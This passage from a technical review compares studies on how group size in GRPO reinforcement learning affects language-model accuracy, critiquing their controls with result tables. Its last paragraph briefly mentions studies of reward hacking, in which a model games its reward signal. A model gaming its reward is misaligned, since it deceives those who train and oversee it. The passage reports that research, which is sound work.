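More accurate updates matter only if they lead to a better policy. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 512 responses per update at every group size, for 200 updates on the puzzles and 500 on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for the method that re-estimates the best group size during training.

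| Task | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 68.8 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 70.6 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| Equation solving | 54.7 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 51.8 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 55.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.7 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 80.2 |

The results for fixed group sizes fit the theory well. Groups of four did best on base conversion, where the formula gives 3.6, and groups of eight did best on decimal arithmetic, where it gives 6.3. On GSM8K, group size made little difference. Groups of two scored only 0.4 points lower than groups of sixteen, even though their squared error was 73% above the minimum, so 500 updates seem to have been enough to average out most of the extra noise.

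The adaptive method beat the best fixed group size on every task, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Its main benefit is avoiding a badly chosen size. A trainer who fixed the size at 64 because it worked on mathematics would lose 11 points on equation solving.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per update and groups of 4 to 128. Averaged over five runs, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint from step 300 to step 800, though most differences were not statistically significant. This result is compatible with a best size of 18, because the error calculated from the measured constants is only 2% above the minimum at 32.

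To test whether the best group size depends on the budget, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, at three budgets. The results are percentages of test problems solved.

| Responses per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
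| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

Groups of 64 did best with the two smaller budgets and groups of 128 with the largest. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the finite training set caused this shift. But sampling prompts without replacement within an update can't explain it, because that subtracts the same amount from the error at every group size. Chance is a simpler explanation. Each score comes from a single run, the scores rise and fall irregularly along each row, and those in the bottom row differ by less than a point. The results are consistent with a best group size that doesn't depend on the budget, but the experiment could not have detected a moderate dependence.

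The same caution applies to the largest experiment in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once per setting, with 256 responses per update. Average accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks was 40.8% with groups of 4, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32, 44.5% with 64, and 45.1% with the adaptive method. The formula gives no reason for groups of 32 to do worse than both 16 and 64, so chance can probably shift these averages by about 3 points, which is much more than the adaptive method's 0.6-point lead over groups of 64.

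Group size also determined how often these runs reused their prompts. The training set had 800 problems, and each run had 300 updates. Runs with groups of four used 64 problems per update and went through the set 24 times, while runs with groups of 64 used four problems per update and went through it 1.5 times. The formula describes the error of a single update, so it doesn't account for any harm from repetition.

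### Two responses against sixteen

The best-known case for very small groups comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared groups of two with groups of sixteen. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on 7,500 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH alone. They tested the models on MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, with 32 attempts at each problem.

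Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen. The smaller groups used 0.15 million responses per run instead of 1.2 million and took 21% of the training time. The distilled model, for example, trained in 7 hours instead of 38.

That percentage includes accuracy the models already had before training. Across the five pairs of runs and five benchmarks, average single-attempt accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with groups of two, and 39.4% after training with groups of sixteen. Groups of two achieved 94% of the improvement that groups of sixteen did. For the distilled model, which started strongest, they achieved 85%.

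The shortfall depended on the model and the measure. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models had lower single-attempt accuracy with groups of two on every benchmark, while the 7-billion-parameter model had higher accuracy in six of its ten comparisons. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was almost the same on average, at 57.7% for groups of two and 57.8% for groups of sixteen. Individual benchmarks varied more:

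| Model and training set | Test | G = 2 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, MATH | AIME 2025, pass@32 | 46.8% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO problems | AMC 2023, single attempt | 64.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO problems | AMC 2023, single attempt | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | AIME 2025, pass@32 | 38.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO problems | OlympiadBench, pass@32 | 45.2% | 39.8% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap of almost ten points in the first row is about three problems.

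The comparison fixed the number of passes through the prompts at ten and the number of responses per update at 512, but not the total number of responses. Groups of two had an eighth as many responses and updates as groups of sixteen, with a learning rate eight times as high to compensate. The result shows that groups of two can train on few responses, but not how best to divide a given budget, because no run with groups of sixteen stopped after 0.15 million responses. If such a run had done equally well, the reduction in responses would have come from shorter training rather than smaller groups.

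A longer experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. They trained on MATH with groups of two, drew new responses whenever a pair tied, and plotted accuracy against training time. Groups of two with resampling did better than ordinary groups of sixteen and took less time. Groups of two also did about as well as groups of sixteen, for the same training time, on geometry problems with diagrams and on writing code. But in the MATH experiment only the groups of two had resampling, so the result mixes the benefit of replacing tied pairs with the effect of group size.

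Wu and colleagues argue that small groups are no worse than large ones on hard prompts if the total number of attempts is the same. Eight visits to a prompt with two attempts each are at least as likely to produce a correct answer as one visit with sixteen, provided that the policy doesn't get worse between visits. The argument is sound, but the totals in their main experiment were not the same. Each prompt got 20 attempts with groups of two and 160 with groups of sixteen. A policy with a constant 2% chance of solving a prompt per attempt would find at least one correct answer 33% of the time with 20 attempts and 96% of the time with 160.

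### When a larger group also means more responses

Several other studies keep the number of prompts fixed and increase the number of responses per prompt. They test whether extra responses help when adding them doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

For example, in *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) ran a sweep on a toy task in which a small model must output eight binary tokens. The reward is 1 if the whole sequence is correct and 0 otherwise, so an untrained model succeeds about once in 256 attempts. Kaddour compared GRPO with a new method, TPO, which calculates how likely each response in the group should become and then trains the policy to match those probabilities. The table gives the percentage of sequences that were wrong after training, averaged over 30 runs.

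| Method | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.4 | 19.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| TPO | 8.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Larger groups look much better here, but Kaddour doesn't mention using fewer prompts to compensate, so groups of 64 apparently used sixteen times as many responses as groups of four. With a fixed budget of responses, larger groups would not have produced more successes. If 1,024 responses from the untrained model were split into groups of four, an average of 4.0 groups would contain at least one success, compared with 3.5 if they were split into groups of 64. As Kaddour notes, group size also changes how strongly a success affects the update.

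Preference training shows the same pattern. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, compared DPO on one pair of responses per prompt with versions that contrast several good and several bad responses at once. In one setting, they used a reward model to rank responses from several models and kept the best eight and the worst eight for each prompt, or eight responses in all for their largest model. In the other, the policy wrote new answers to mathematics problems and a checker sorted them into right and wrong. Using several responses worked better than using a single pair in both settings.

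When the responses already exist, as in the first setting, using the extra ones only adds training time, so discarding them saves little. This isn't an argument against groups of two in GRPO, where the trainer could generate responses to other prompts instead. Memory was the practical obstacle to larger groups, because the loss for a prompt depends on all its responses together. Leng and colleagues avoid this by calculating each response's weight in a preliminary pass and then training on the responses separately.

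Outside language modelling, however, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found that smaller groups did better than larger ones. In *Learning Without Critics?*, they applied GRPO to standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot run, with a budget of one million simulation steps per run. The result held even when they controlled for how often the policy was updated. They suggest that the way they formed groups was responsible. A control task has no prompt, so each group combined unrelated episodes that happened to run in parallel. The case for larger groups in language models assumes that every response in a group answers the same prompt.

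### Why the results disagree

The studies give different answers largely because a larger group means something different in each:

| Study | Held fixed | What else a larger group changed | Which size did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Responses per update | Fewer prompts per update | 32 on GSM8K, 64 or 128 on MATH |
| *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* | Responses per update, number of updates | Fewer prompts per update | 4 or 8 on puzzles, no clear winner on mathematics |
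| Wu and colleagues | Passes through the prompts, responses per update | More responses and more updates | 16, by a small margin |
| Kaddour | Apparently prompts per update | More responses | 32 for GRPO, 64 for TPO |
| Leng and colleagues | Prompts | More responses per prompt | Several responses over a single pair |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | Simulation steps | More unrelated episodes per group | Smaller groups |

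The best group size also depends on how success is measured. In experiments by Plyusov and colleagues, training with groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy on a single attempt at mathematics, but groups of two gave the highest accuracy over 256 attempts.

The formula covers only how to divide a fixed number of responses per update between more prompts and more responses to each prompt, with the same group size for every prompt. It does not determine how many updates to make. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* notes that, within a total budget, using more responses per update makes each update more accurate but leaves fewer updates. It also notes that prompts of different difficulty may need groups of different sizes. Its experiments do not test either point.

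### What the accuracy tests leave out

All the language-model sweeps in this section measured performance on tasks with checkable answers. Wu and colleagues say they have not tested continuous rewards. The control-task study used graded rewards, but it measured only how much reward the policies earned, not whether group size changed how they earned it.

This gap matters because the formula for the best group size leaves out the division by the standard deviation. When GRPO divides by it, group size can change which behaviour is favoured. In the earlier example, GRPO favoured the safe style with pairs and the bold style with larger groups. In that case, spending the budget on more pairs would only make the push toward the safe style steadier.

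Noise shared by a whole group also changes the best group size, even with centring alone. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.99, a single outcome decides every score in a group, so in the formula the luck of that outcome counts as variation between prompts and increases c₁. If every prompt concerns a different event of this kind and the policy has only one adjustable parameter, c₃/c₁ is about 2.4 and the best group size is three. With the same total number of forecasts, groups of sixteen would have almost four times the squared error, because they would cover far fewer events. A real model has many more parameters, and the noise in them would raise the best size, but scoring more events would still help average out the luck of individual outcomes, which adding forecasts of the same event cannot do.

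Three studies from earlier sections varied the group size with graded rewards. Ono and colleagues studied reward hacking, as did Wang, and Umer and colleagues studied judged quality. None tested whether training with pairs gives a policy a different attitude to risk than training with larger groups, although that is where the mathematics predicts the clearest change in behaviour.
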